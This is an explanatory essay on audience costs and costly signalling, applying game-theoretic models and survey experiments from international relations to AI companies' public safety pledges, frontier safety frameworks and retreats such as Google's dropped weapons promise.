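# Audience costs and public pledges: when saying it in public makes a commitment stick

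## What audience costs are and who the audiences of a pledge are

An audience cost is how much worse off someone is after making a public promise and breaking it than if they had never made it. The term comes from the study of international crises, where it is applied to leaders who threaten war and then back down, but companies make public promises too. In June 2018 Google published a list of "AI applications we will not pursue", which included weapons and surveillance that breaks international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025, and in the spring of 2026 it agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, but Google went ahead with it (Nolan 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

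### Pledges, retreats and the difference between them

A pledge is a public statement that its maker will or will not do a stated thing. A red line is a pledge to stop, refuse or act if events reach a stated limit. In diplomacy, a red line is usually a threat against somebody else. Albert Wolf, writing for the Modern War Institute, describes it as a line in the sand that an opponent crosses at its peril. AI companies mostly draw red lines around their own conduct, so the company that makes the promise is also the one that might cross the line.

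A retreat means breaking, dropping or weakening a pledge, or quietly letting it lapse. Google's 2025 deletion counts as a retreat, although the company announced no weapon that day. A pledge is cheap talk if the pledger loses nothing by making or breaking it. The wording alone doesn't determine this, because a promise that nobody enforces is cheap talk whether it is solemn or casual.

The audience cost itself, a term that goes back to Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, is a difference between two losses:

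audience cost = (loss from pledging and then retreating) − (loss from the same conduct with no pledge)

Measuring an audience cost requires subtracting the disapproval a leader would have faced without making the threat. In an American survey that Tomz (2009) describes in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, 49 percent of respondents disapproved of a president who threatened an invading country and then did nothing, while 33 percent disapproved of a president who stayed out from the start. The audience cost was the 16-point difference, so treating the full 49 percent as the audience cost would overstate it threefold.

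The same subtraction changes how we read Google's history. In April 2018 thousands of its employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and dozens resigned the following month, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. That outcry included no audience cost, because Google had not yet published its list and staff were objecting to the work itself. The 2026 letter, which came after Google had made a promise and dropped it, eventually gathered about a thousand signatures. Some of those people would have signed even if Google had never made the promise. To isolate the audience cost, we would need to compare Google with an otherwise identical company that had never published the list and then signed the same contract. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar terms,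 but they differ from Google in too many other ways to serve as that comparison.

The difference need not be positive. Tomz sets out three views that scholars have held. Citizens may punish an empty threat. They may not care, because bluffing can be sensible or because only the outcome of the crisis matters to them. Or they may give a leader credit for trying. Wolf points to two retreats that the public largely welcomed, Barack Obama's over chemical weapons in Syria and the British and French concessions at Munich in 1938.

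Most of this work concerns threats to act, whereas a safety pledge is usually a promise to hold back. Levy and colleagues argue in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (2015) that if people dislike it when leaders' actions don't match their words, they should also punish a leader who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it.

### Why anyone would want to be bound

A bargainer can gain by giving up options, as the economist Thomas Schelling showed in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and will forfeit $5,000 if he does. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so he would rather walk away. If the seller can see the bet and prefers $16,000 to no sale, the seller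 gives in. Schelling later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he got the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a famous book on game theory.

Reputation can replace the bet. If paying more would mean an intolerable loss of prestige for the buyer, and everyone would find out, then publicly declaring a maximum price is enough to commit the buyer to it.

The house buyer commits himself to influence someone else. A person can also commit himself to control his own later behavior, and this motive is closer to that of a company drawing a safety red line. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, considers decisions where a person's preferences when he acts will differ from his earlier ones, and he wants the earlier ones to win. In his example, a traveler who knows he will want to watch the late movie asks for a hotel room without a television,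 and would even pay extra for it.

An AI company can foresee a similar situation, in which it has a finished model, a lot of money already spent, a competitor perhaps weeks from release, and colleagues who believe the world is better off if their model comes first. Reasons to go ahead will be easy to find. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that when Google dropped its weapons promise, two of its executives wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies needed to lead it. A company that expects to hear such arguments, and worries that they will seem too persuasive at the time, has a motive to set up a penalty for going ahead before it faces the decision.

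But the later decision-maker may know more. Schelling concedes that he is not a neutral judge between the self who sets the alarm and the self who wants to stay in bed, because he only writes when he is awake. In its 2018 post, Google called its principles "concrete standards" and, a paragraph later, said it was willing to adapt as it learned. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether someone changed their mind because they learned something or is only claiming so to cover a lapse. Schelling observed in the 1956 essay that anyone who gives way needs an excuse, ideally a reinterpretation of the original commitment that the other side will accept.

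A public pledge also differs from the bet in the house example, where somebody else holds the buyer's $5,000. The seller could pay that person to release the buyer, so Schelling suggests betting with so many people that buying them all off would cost too much. A public pledge already has this advantage, since no company can negotiate a release from millions of people. But its force depends on each of them noticing the retreat and bothering to respond.

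### Three ways a statement can hold its maker

The theory of audience costs describes punishment by others, which depends on what they can see. Schelling insisted that both the commitment and the outcome must be known. That condition is hard to meet in military AI. OpenAI stated three red lines when it signed its own Pentagon deal, including no mass domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons. But on a classified network cut off from the outside, a supplier cannot see what users ask the model or what they do with the answers, as The Next Web explained in its coverage of the Google letter. If the company cannot tell whether anyone has crossed a red line, its customers and staff can't either.

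People may also stick to what they have said because they like to be consistent. This motive doesn't depend on punishment, and it could work even on someone who could back down without anyone noticing. It is much less clear how far it applies to corporations. Google removed the promises Sundar Pichai first set out in 2018 while he was still chief executive, so keeping the same leader was not enough to make the company keep them.

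Finally, a law can attach a penalty to breaking a pledge. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a promise that began as voluntary becomes legally binding. Enforcement requires an official who is willing and able to bring a case, but not an angry audience.

### Who is watching an AI company, and what they can withhold

Customers can take their money elsewhere. After OpenAI publicly supported the limits its rival Anthropic had insisted on, then signed with the Pentagon, some users boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Google's contract came later and drew less scrutiny, although the legal experts Nolan spoke to thought it was more permissive. The Pentagon is also a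 customer, and it was asking for the limits to be removed.

Staff can withhold their work, and recruits can decline to join. In 2018 that was enough to make Google let the Maven contract lapse. By 2026 employees had less bargaining power. One former employee, who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had since shut down the internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that staff could use to organize. Some workers sought leverage in another way. Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that Google DeepMind's workers in Britain had begun a bid to form the first union at a frontier AI lab.

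Investors can withhold capital, though it is doubtful that they would do so to defend a safety pledge. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* relays a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the backers of billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate commitments that interfere with returns. If so, investors would punish a company for keeping its pledge. The argument is based on investors' incentives and includes no measurement of what they have done.

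Rival companies are an unusual audience for a pledge because they may profit when a company retreats from it. They can respond by withholding their own restraint. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, indicate in their safety rules that they weigh a model's risk against the risk that competitors' models already pose. One company's retreat can therefore loosen the standard for the next and give it an excuse. By the time Google signed, it could point out that others had accepted the same terms. Restraint may spread the same way. Within nine hours on September 12, 2026, the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

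Governments can withhold contracts and legal permission to punish a company for breaking a pledge or for keeping one. After Anthropic kept a red line by refusing the "any lawful purpose" language, the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. A pledge binds only if retreating hurts the company more than standing firm, and a powerful audience can make standing firm hurt more.

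The general public can withhold trust, and it can withhold votes from politicians who don't regulate AI companies, but it otherwise has little direct influence over the companies. Most of the people protected by a pledge about biological weapons are members of the public who buy nothing from the company that made it. To punish the company for backing out, they have to work through one of the other audiences, most likely a government.

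### Frontier safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Many of the AI industry's red lines are in frontier safety frameworks, the rules companies publish for testing their strongest models and for what they will do if those models prove dangerous. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A framework typically names capabilities that would pose a severe risk, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and prescribes tests for them, security against theft of the model, and safeguards against misuse.

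The building block is the if-then commitment, an idea Holden Karnofsky helped to develop. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he gives it this form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the company will delay release or development until they are. In his example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The company may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A company that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

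Karnofsky recommends this form of pledge partly as a compromise. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon get real protections, and people who doubt those capabilities will ever arrive can sign expecting to do little more than some testing. This makes the pledge easy to give, but it also means that some signatories never expected to have to hold back, and they would have to do so when they are most tempted to go ahead.

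The texts leave room for that temptation. Google DeepMind's early framework provided that, if a model outran its safeguards, the company would pause "or implement additional protocols". In METR's 2025 survey, eight of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting development, and all twelve contained a procedure for revising the framework. Companies have used these procedures. Outside reviewers found that Anthropic (whose changed scaling policy is the best-known case), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers worked for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which judged that the frameworks "have weak teeth". The institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI and grades strictly, but anyone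 can compare a pause clause with its earlier version.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018), separate the dispute over whether audience costs exist from the dispute over how anyone could tell. On the second, Tomz explains that the historical record is misleading because leaders who expect a harsh reaction avoid backing down. The largest audience costs therefore go unobserved, and the retreats that do occur come disproportionately from leaders who expected to get away with them. The same must hold for companies, which can also decline to make a pledge if breaking it would carry high audience costs.

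Formal models get around the problem by assumption. They can show how large a penalty must be before a promise becomes believable, but not whether anyone incurs it. Survey experiments measure the difference directly by assigning the empty promise at random, although respondents lose nothing by disapproving of an imaginary president. Historical crises have real stakes, and documents from them may show what leaders feared at the time, but they are subject to the selection that Tomz describes. Psychologists' experiments on public commitment test whether people keep to what they have said when no one else enforces it. Stock prices and sales measure broken trust in money, chiefly the trust of people who deal with the firm.

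Some audits of AI companies grade the promises themselves. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, calculate that a company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 51 percent, almost triple the median. Other audits check whether a company did what it promised. For these, auditors need evidence of the company's conduct, much of which only the company holds.

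## Formal models of how a price for backing down makes a promise believable

A leader who is bluffing can make the same threat as one who would go to war over a disputed province, so the opponent has little reason to believe either. In his 1994 article, Fearon used game theory to work out how a penalty for backing down could help an opponent tell a real threat from a bluff.

### A crisis as a contest of endurance

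Fearon modeled a crisis as a war of attrition, in which two states dispute a prize and each tries to outlast the other. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate, which means staying in the public confrontation a little longer. If either side attacks, the crisis ends in war, and both states would rather have stayed out of the dispute than fight. If one leader backs down, the other state gets the prize and he suffers an audience cost, which is larger the longer the confrontation has lasted. Resolve is private, because each leader knows how much a war would hurt his own country but can only guess how much it would hurt the other.

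Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, writes the audience cost in its simplest form as c × t, where t is the time since the crisis began and c is the rate at which the cost builds. As an invented example, suppose each country would lose 60 in a war, and the audience cost grows by 3 a day for a democratic leader and 2 a day for an autocrat. After day 20 the democrat would lose more by backing down than by fighting, so nobody should expect her to back down. The autocrat doesn't reach that point until day 30. If both leaders knew all this, the autocrat would see that if he waited until day 20, he would have to concede to an opponent who could no longer retreat, and would lose 40. He would do better to concede on the first day and lose nothing.

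Leaders who don't know each other's costs of war play a game with a horizon, a date after which nobody backs down. A leader never backs down if war would cost less than the audience cost of backing down on that date. All other leaders back down before it. Suppose the horizon is day 15, when the audience cost is 45 for the democrat and 30 for the autocrat, and each country's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The democrat then has a 45 percent chance of holding out to the end, and the autocrat has a 30 percent chance.

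Each day without a concession makes it more likely that the opponent is the type that will fight. By the horizon, every leader who was going to give in has done so. Each leader who remains then knows that the other prefers war to retreat, so attacking becomes rational.

In Fearon's model, who backs down once a crisis has begun depends on which leader has the stronger audience at home. Military strength and interests that everyone can observe have no direct effect, because leaders already took them into account when deciding whether to enter the crisis. Fearon expected this to favor democracies, whose voters can easily remove a leader, and to make their threats and promises more believable to other states.

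### Tying hands and sinking costs

Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, points out that leaders in the 1994 game do sometimes bluff. They escalate for a while, hoping the opponent will give in, and accept the audience cost if the opponent doesn't. The result changes when a leader chooses the full size of the signal at once, before the opponent decides whether to challenge. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, analyzed that case and compared two kinds of signal. A leader can tie his hands by creating a cost that he incurs only if he fails to follow through, or he can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, and lose that money whatever he does next.

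In this model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. A leader who intends to fight will never incur the cost of backing down, so he can make it as large as he likes. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) explains that an opponent who understands this takes a limited commitment as a sign of weakness. A bluffer must therefore stake just as much to be believed, but then he would rather fight than back down, so his threat is no longer a bluff. With sunk costs, a leader who intends to fight spends more than the prize would be worth to a bluffer.

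Leaders do better on average by tying their hands with a public pledge than by spending money on mobilization, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. Money spent on mobilization is gone even if the opponent yields, whereas a leader who has made a pledge loses nothing in that case. But if the opponent challenges him anyway, he will fight over something he might otherwise have let go.

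Real leaders do bluff, and Fearon acknowledged that his model did not explain why. The result depends on strong assumptions. The leader can choose how large a penalty to risk, everyone can see the penalty, the audience is certain to impose it, and the leader's preferences stay the same between making the commitment and being tested on it. A company that pledges to hold back a dangerous AI model may meet none of these conditions.

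### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a pledger gains B = 50 if others believe the pledge, perhaps by winning customers or gentler regulation. Keeping the pledge costs a committed pledger 20 and an uncommitted one 100. A pledger who backs down incurs an audience cost of a = 150 if the audience notices, which happens with probability p, so the expected cost of backing down is p × a.

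| Maker (illustrative) | Pledge and keep it | Pledge, then retreat | No pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed, p = 0.5 | 30 | −25 | 0 |
| Uncommitted, p = 0.5 | −50 | −25 | 0 |
| Committed, p = 0.2 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Uncommitted, p = 0.2 | −50 | 20 | 0 |

At p = 0.5, the average penalty for retreating is 75. This exceeds the 50 to be gained, so the uncommitted maker does not pledge. The committed maker pledges and keeps its word, so anyone who hears a pledge can infer that its maker is committed. At p = 0.2, the average penalty is only 30, so the uncommitted maker also pledges, gains the 50 and later retreats. Since both kinds of maker pledge, observers cannot infer from a pledge whether its maker is committed. The uncommitted maker's decision changes where p × a equals B, which here means a one-in-three chance that the audience notices.

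Shrewd observers would stop giving the full reward of 50 for a pledge that tells them nothing. Suppose half of all makers are committed and observers scale the reward to the share of pledgers who are committed. If every uncommitted maker pledged, the reward would fall to 25, which is less than the expected cost of retreating, and some of them would stop pledging. The reward and the number of pledgers stop changing when two-thirds of the uncommitted makers pledge. Committed makers are then 60 percent of all pledgers, and the reward is 30. The pledge is slightly informative again, but a committed maker now gains only 10 by pledging instead of 30 because other makers pledge dishonestly.

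A maker can also pledge honestly and later find that keeping its word has become more costly. At p = 0.5, if the committed maker's cost rises from 20 to 60 after it has collected the 50, it still keeps its word, because retreating would cost 75. It loses 10 overall and might wish it had never pledged, but the pledge holds it to something it would otherwise drop. If the cost rises to 90, it retreats. To prevent that, the audience would need either a better than 60 percent chance of noticing or a penalty above 180.

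The example takes for granted that somebody wants to impose the 150.

### Why an audience would punish a sensible retreat

Fearon only briefly explained why citizens would punish a leader who escalates and then backs down. He argued that if they could write a "wage contract" for their leader, they would want it to include this penalty, because a leader who faces it bargains better. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz doubted this. According to Ashworth and Ramsay (2022) in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, he asked why voters would punish a leader for being caught bluffing when any poker player knows that bluffing can be good play.

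Slantchev adds that voters may want to commit to punishing a leader who backs down but be unable to do so. If wanting to commit were enough, he observes, the leader could just as well promise to resign after backing down. By the time the leader backs down, the threat of punishment has already failed to win the crisis, and voters have to decide whether to remove someone who may have made the right decision.

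Punishing a leader for a broken promise makes more sense if voters learn something about the leader from it. In *International Crises and Domestic Politics* (Smith 1998), more able leaders get better results in a crisis, and voters use those results to judge ability. Only the least competent leaders break their promises, so voters remove them for incompetence rather than to avenge the promise. Slantchev objects that in the version of the model where threats are informative, a leader who expects to back down never makes a threat. Voters therefore never see a broken threat, and Smith has to assume what they would conclude from one.

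In Slantchev's own explanation, audience costs depend on what citizens can find out. Citizens have no reason to punish a retreat by a leader who wants the same things they do and merely knows more, because they would have retreated too. They have a reason only if they discover that the leader did something they would have rejected had they known what the leader knew. In his model, the leader and the opposition both learn whether a policy is good. The leader decides whether to continue it, and the opposition decides whether to object, at the risk of repression. Both want office, so citizens can't simply trust what either says. Citizens who rely on politicians alone learn enough to impose audience costs only in some regimes between democracy and autocracy, and only under restrictive conditions.

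Even a fairly inaccurate free press changes this, as long as it is more likely to report success when a policy is good and failure when it is bad. How well a democracy's leaders can commit then depends on how far the country protects the media from political manipulation. This weakens Fearon's claim that democracies are better at signaling, since a country can hold elections and still have poorly informed voters.

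Ashworth and Ramsay come closest to answering Schultz. The citizens in their model care about how much of a disputed resource their country gets and what a war costs, but place no value on consistency. Their leader learns privately how likely the country is to win a war, then either keeps the status quo or demands more. If the leader demands more, the other country can make an offer, which the leader either accepts or rejects by going to war. Ashworth and Ramsay ask what chance of staying in office citizens should give the leader after each outcome to get the best result for themselves.

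The best rule is always harsher on a leader who starts a crisis and then settles than on one who never starts a crisis. This deters leaders with poor chances in a war from starting crises just to collect settlement offers. If they did, the other country would realize it and offer less.

Whether citizens should also punish a leader more for backing down than for fighting depends on the cost of war. Suppose the country starts with 40 percent of the resource, a war would cost each side a tenth of the whole, and the leader bears 80 percent of the citizens' cost. In one optimal arrangement, citizens keep the leader in office with probability 1 if there is no crisis, 0.80 after a settlement and 0.78 after a war. If war would cost each side three-tenths, these probabilities become 1, 0.55 and 0.64. Citizens punish backing down more than fighting in this second case because doing so improves the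 leader's bargaining position enough to secure an offer that prevents war.

Ashworth and Ramsay fix the citizens' rule in advance, so they do not fully answer Slantchev's objection about whether citizens would carry it out. The leaders in their model are all equally able, so citizens neither gain nor lose by replacing one. The audiences of an AI company, however, can be left worse off by punishing it. An employee who resigns gives up a salary, and a customer who leaves may have to use a worse product. But customers have a selfish reason to avoid a seller who might cheat them again.

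These theories disagree about the hardest case, in which a company drops a safety pledge for good reasons. By Slantchev's reasoning, the company should face no penalty if outsiders can confirm that they would have dropped the pledge too. If Ashworth and Ramsay's logic applies to companies, it should be punished anyway, because excusing sensible retreats would encourage companies to make pledges they never expected to keep.

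### How a larger penalty can backfire

Audience costs inform an opponent by making it hard to back down, which can trap both sides. In the invented crisis above, both leaders would rather fight than back down after day 30. If neither knew the other's costs and both held on that long, hoping the other would give in, they would fight a war that cost each of them 60. Either could have avoided the war by giving up the prize on the first day, at no cost.

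Companies that promise restraint don't risk a war in this way, but they can be stuck with a pledge that no longer makes sense. In the pledge example, the committed maker kept paying 60 because retreating would have cost it 75. If its costs had risen because it had learned that the restriction protected nobody, the penalty would have kept it paying for a restriction that did no good.

Özyurt shows that a stronger audience can even cost a leader the prize. He keeps Fearon's game but adds a probability z that a leader is stubborn for reasons unrelated to the crisis and will never back down. Between two otherwise identical states, the one whose audience costs build faster has the advantage only if

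v / w > z / (1 − z)

where v is the value of the prize and w the cost of war. With a prize worth 50 and a war costing 60, the left side is 0.83. If one leader in five is stubborn, the right side is 0.25 and the faster-building cost helps. If half are stubborn, the right side is 1 and it hurts.

The democrat loses more by waiting because her audience cost grows by 3 a day. She will wait only if the autocrat is fairly likely to concede soon, so at the start he has about a 6 percent chance of conceding each day, compared with 4 percent for her. If neither has conceded after two weeks, the wait has therefore done more to convince her that he is stubborn than to convince him that she is. Özyurt thinks this may help explain why leaders use explicit threats so selectively. The first President Bush, for example, openly threatened Saddam Hussein over Kuwait but stayed vague about Bosnia.

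The trouble comes from how fast the cost grows. Adding a fixed amount to the cost from the start always helps the state that bears it, whatever the other values in the model. For a pledge, this would favor a forfeit that is large from the first day over public anger that grows only as attention does.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated each country's audience costs using a model in which disputes can recur indefinitely. Raising one country's audience costs led it to start more disputes, since it could count on standing firm and making its opponent back down, but larger audience costs would mean more peace worldwide.

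### Four kinds of costly signal

Tying hands and sinking costs differ in both timing and conditionality. A leader who ties his hands incurs a cost later, and only if he backs down, while a leader who sinks costs incurs them immediately, whatever he does next. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that timing and conditionality can vary separately, which allows two more kinds of signal. Installment costs arise in the future whatever the sender does. Reducible costs arise up front, but the sender can recover some of them by following through.

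Suppose the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country to show that it will defend that ally. Construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. Maintenance can be the bigger commitment. Quek estimates it at about $260 million a year for one NATO nuclear base, while the special infrastructure for holding the weapons at existing airbases cost $384 million in total. A country that builds bomb shelters pays a reducible cost, because the shelters offset part of the expense by saving lives and property if it goes to war.

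Real signals often combine several kinds. Mobilizing troops costs money, but it also makes victory more likely and draws an audience. A sender may be able to stop paying installment costs, so a promise to fund something every year may need a second commitment to support it. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a sender more credible even when they were low, while the other three kinds of signal did so only when the cost was high.

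*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the four kinds to military AI, governments' promotion of "democratic AI", and how companies release large language models.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | Example from diplomacy | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Only a sender who backs down pays | Public threat | Policy statements; public commitments to test models |
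| Sunk costs | At the start | None | Building a base abroad | Licensing rules; large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Maintaining the base | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for chips in data centers |
| Reducible costs | At the start | Following through recovers part of the cost | Bomb shelters | More interpretable models; work on standards |

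The classification is useful but loose. CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down, but that definition fits only tying hands, not sunk costs. Complying with a licensing regime every year looks more like an installment cost. Investing in interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect, is a reducible cost only if the investment pays off better for a company that behaves well. Otherwise it is a sunk cost. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may think about these costs differently from governments.

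A company's public commitment to test models ties its hands only if someone would notice a skipped test and penalize the company for it.

### Threats to act and promises to refrain

Yoder argues that a promise of restraint is systematically harder to make believable than a threat, partly because an honest sender has more to lose by proving it. A state that really will fight loses nothing by tying its hands, but a peaceful state usually has to give something up to show that it is peaceful, for instance by cutting its army, which leaves it exposed to third parties. Honest states are therefore reluctant to send strong signals of restraint, and dishonest states can copy the weak ones. AI safety pledges are usually promises of restraint, and a company that promises to pause is in a similar position, since even a sincere pause can let competitors overtake it.

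As a state grows stronger, its threats become more credible because it will be more willing to fight later, but its promises become less credible because even a state with hostile aims would behave well while it was weak. Yoder writes that American observers faced this problem with China in the early 2000s, when both a peaceful China and an ambitious one had good reason to cooperate.

The audience may also be less willing to punish a broken assurance than an abandoned threat. Voters who dislike concessions to a rival have little reason to punish a leader who breaks a promise to make one, and Yoder cites experiments that found weaker audience costs for such assurances than for threats, or none. Fearon recognized that tied hands suit a short crisis better than a long-term strategy, because leaders and circumstances change. A leader usually has to carry out or abandon a threat within one crisis,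 but a promise never to build something has to hold for as long as building it is possible. Outsiders also have more trouble seeing whether anyone has broken such a promise.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider an extreme case in which the United States might develop AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of rival states, and those states might attack first to prevent it. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use AI in this way. A penalty for breaking the promise may look large today but be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Intentions can also change, because a government that means to keep its promise may lose power to one that doesn't, or may become more ambitious once it is able to gain more.

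Audience costs look weak here. American voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary if the United States gains by it, and other countries may no longer be able to punish the breach. Sunk and installment costs work no better. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, so it would accept the same costs and wait. In the worked example, the benefit B of being believed would include everything the aggressor hopes to seize later, and p × a would have to exceed all of it.

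Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets placed in escrow that the United States would recover only if it kept its word. They also consider removing the option to break it, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with an attack on another country's sovereignty. But nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and rivals would have to verify both that the known systems would refuse and that no secret ones existed. They argue for trying anyway, because rivals may doubt that such an advantage is possible or that the United States would abuse it, so a partial reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking.

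An AI company could use escrow at a much smaller scale by depositing money that it would lose if it crossed its own red line. The penalty would no longer depend on how angry customers or employees were. Escrow could raise the penalty, a, as high as the company was willing to go, but it wouldn't change p, the chance that somebody would find out the company had crossed the line.

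## Survey experiments on whether citizens punish leaders who back down

Most of these models assume that somebody will punish a broken promise. Survey experiments test that assumption by comparing people who read about a broken promise with people who read about similar conduct that broke no promise.

### The invaded neighbor

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of this kind. The 16-point audience cost given earlier comes from its 2004 internet survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,127 American adults. Everyone read that a country had sent its military to take over a neighbor. The invader ended up in control whether the president stayed out or made an empty threat, so people who read about the threat weren't reacting to a worse outcome.

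Respondents were randomly assigned to read one version or the other, so the two groups should have been alike in everything else, including how many wanted to help the neighbor. The margin of error around the 16 points runs from 10 to 22.

Tomz also randomly varied the background, such as whether the invader was strong or weak and whether the invasion would harm American safety and the American economy. The size of the penalty varied with these details, but it appeared under a wide range of conditions. It also appeared throughout the population and was largest among politically active people, who have the most influence on policy.

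When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72 percent cited the inconsistency between the president's words and actions. But people aren't always good judges of their own reasons, and much of the later work uses experiments to try to find out what they were really objecting to.

### Vague threats, specific threats and lost wars

In Fearon's war-of-attrition model, the audience cost grows from the start of the confrontation. Tomz's results only partly fit this model, because the penalty for backing down was larger once fighting had started, but adding a show of force to a verbal threat did not measurably increase it. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, suspected that a president could increase the penalty with words alone.

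They gave a similar story to 10,400 Americans in late 2006. When the president said the United States would stay out, and it did, 40 percent approved of him. When he said the United States would "not tolerate" the invasion but then let it happen, 25 percent approved. When he said the US military would protect the smaller country but then sent no troops, 16 percent approved. Compared with staying out as promised, backing down lowered his approval by 15 points after the vague threat and 24 points after the specific one.

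Only one of the two phrases mentions the military, so they differ in strength as well as precision, and we can't tell from the experiment which difference matters. But the pattern seems to hold elsewhere. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear weapons, cites an experiment by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023) in which people punished leaders more for abandoning explicit nuclear threats than ambiguous ones. If the same is true of companies, Google DeepMind would be punished less for breaking its promise to pause "or implement additional protocols" than for breaking a plain promise to pause. Its promise should also persuade fewer people, because a company that didn't intend to pause could make it with little risk.

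A second experiment, with 2,500 registered voters in October 2008, included presidents who kept their threats. Approval was 35 percent for a president who stayed out and 24 percent for one who threatened and backed down. It was 40 percent for a president who threatened, fought for a year, lost 4,000 soldiers and failed to drive the invader out, and 55 percent if he won.

Backing down was by far the worst choice for a president who had made a specific threat, worse even than losing a war. Fearon's results hold regardless of the military odds only if leaders can stake so much that they would rather fight and lose than back down. The approval figures suggest that an American president can do this, but they don't include anything else he might care about, such as the 4,000 deaths themselves, and the respondents had lost nobody.

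### Inconsistency or dislike of the policy

A president who backs down in these stories has made a threat as well as broken his word, while a president who stays out has done neither. Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, points out that people may object to the threat itself. A dove who thinks the president should never have threatened anyone will disapprove of him whether or not he follows through. Chaudoin also worries about hawks who wanted military action, but they should be just as unhappy with a president who stayed out, so subtracting one president's ratings from the other's ought to remove most of their objection.

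Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, designed an experiment to separate the penalty for inconsistency from the penalty for making a threat, which they call a belligerence cost. They concluded that the usual design may exaggerate how much people care about inconsistency. In an invented example, 50 percent of people approve of a president who stays out, the threat to use force alone lowers approval to 42 percent, and backing down lowers it further to 30 percent. The usual experiment compares only the first and last figures, so it would measure an audience cost of 20 points, 8 of which are a belligerence cost.

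The relevant figure depends on when the leader is deciding. Before he makes the threat, he should consider all 20 points. Once he has made it, he has lost 8 points whatever he does next, and backing down would lose him only the other 12. An experiment that reports the total therefore overstates how strongly a threat commits the leader who has made it.

In some disputes, people may object only to the threat. *Trade Rage*, a survey experiment about tariffs, found that Americans punished a president for threatening to impose them but generally supported backing down. People probably react differently to a safety pledge, since they are more likely to welcome a promise of restraint than to resent it. A company that breaks its pledge might then lose more than the goodwill it gained by making it, so comparing it only with a company that never pledged would understate how much people minded the breach.

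In his own experiment, Chaudoin tested how much people care about consistency when they already have a view of the policy. He distinguishes a consistency effect, the reaction to a gap between a leader's words and actions, from a policy effect, the reaction to the action itself, regardless of what the leader had said. In the spring of 2012 he recruited about 3,500 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They read about a fictional American firm, Arena Inc., that was losing customers to a cheaper European maker of metal brackets. The president had to decide whether to restrict imports.

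All participants read that restrictions would save jobs at Arena. Some then read one of three arguments against restrictions: that they would break free trade agreements with Europe, cost jobs at construction companies, or have unspecified "adverse consequences". The others read no counterargument. In every version, the president imposed the restrictions.

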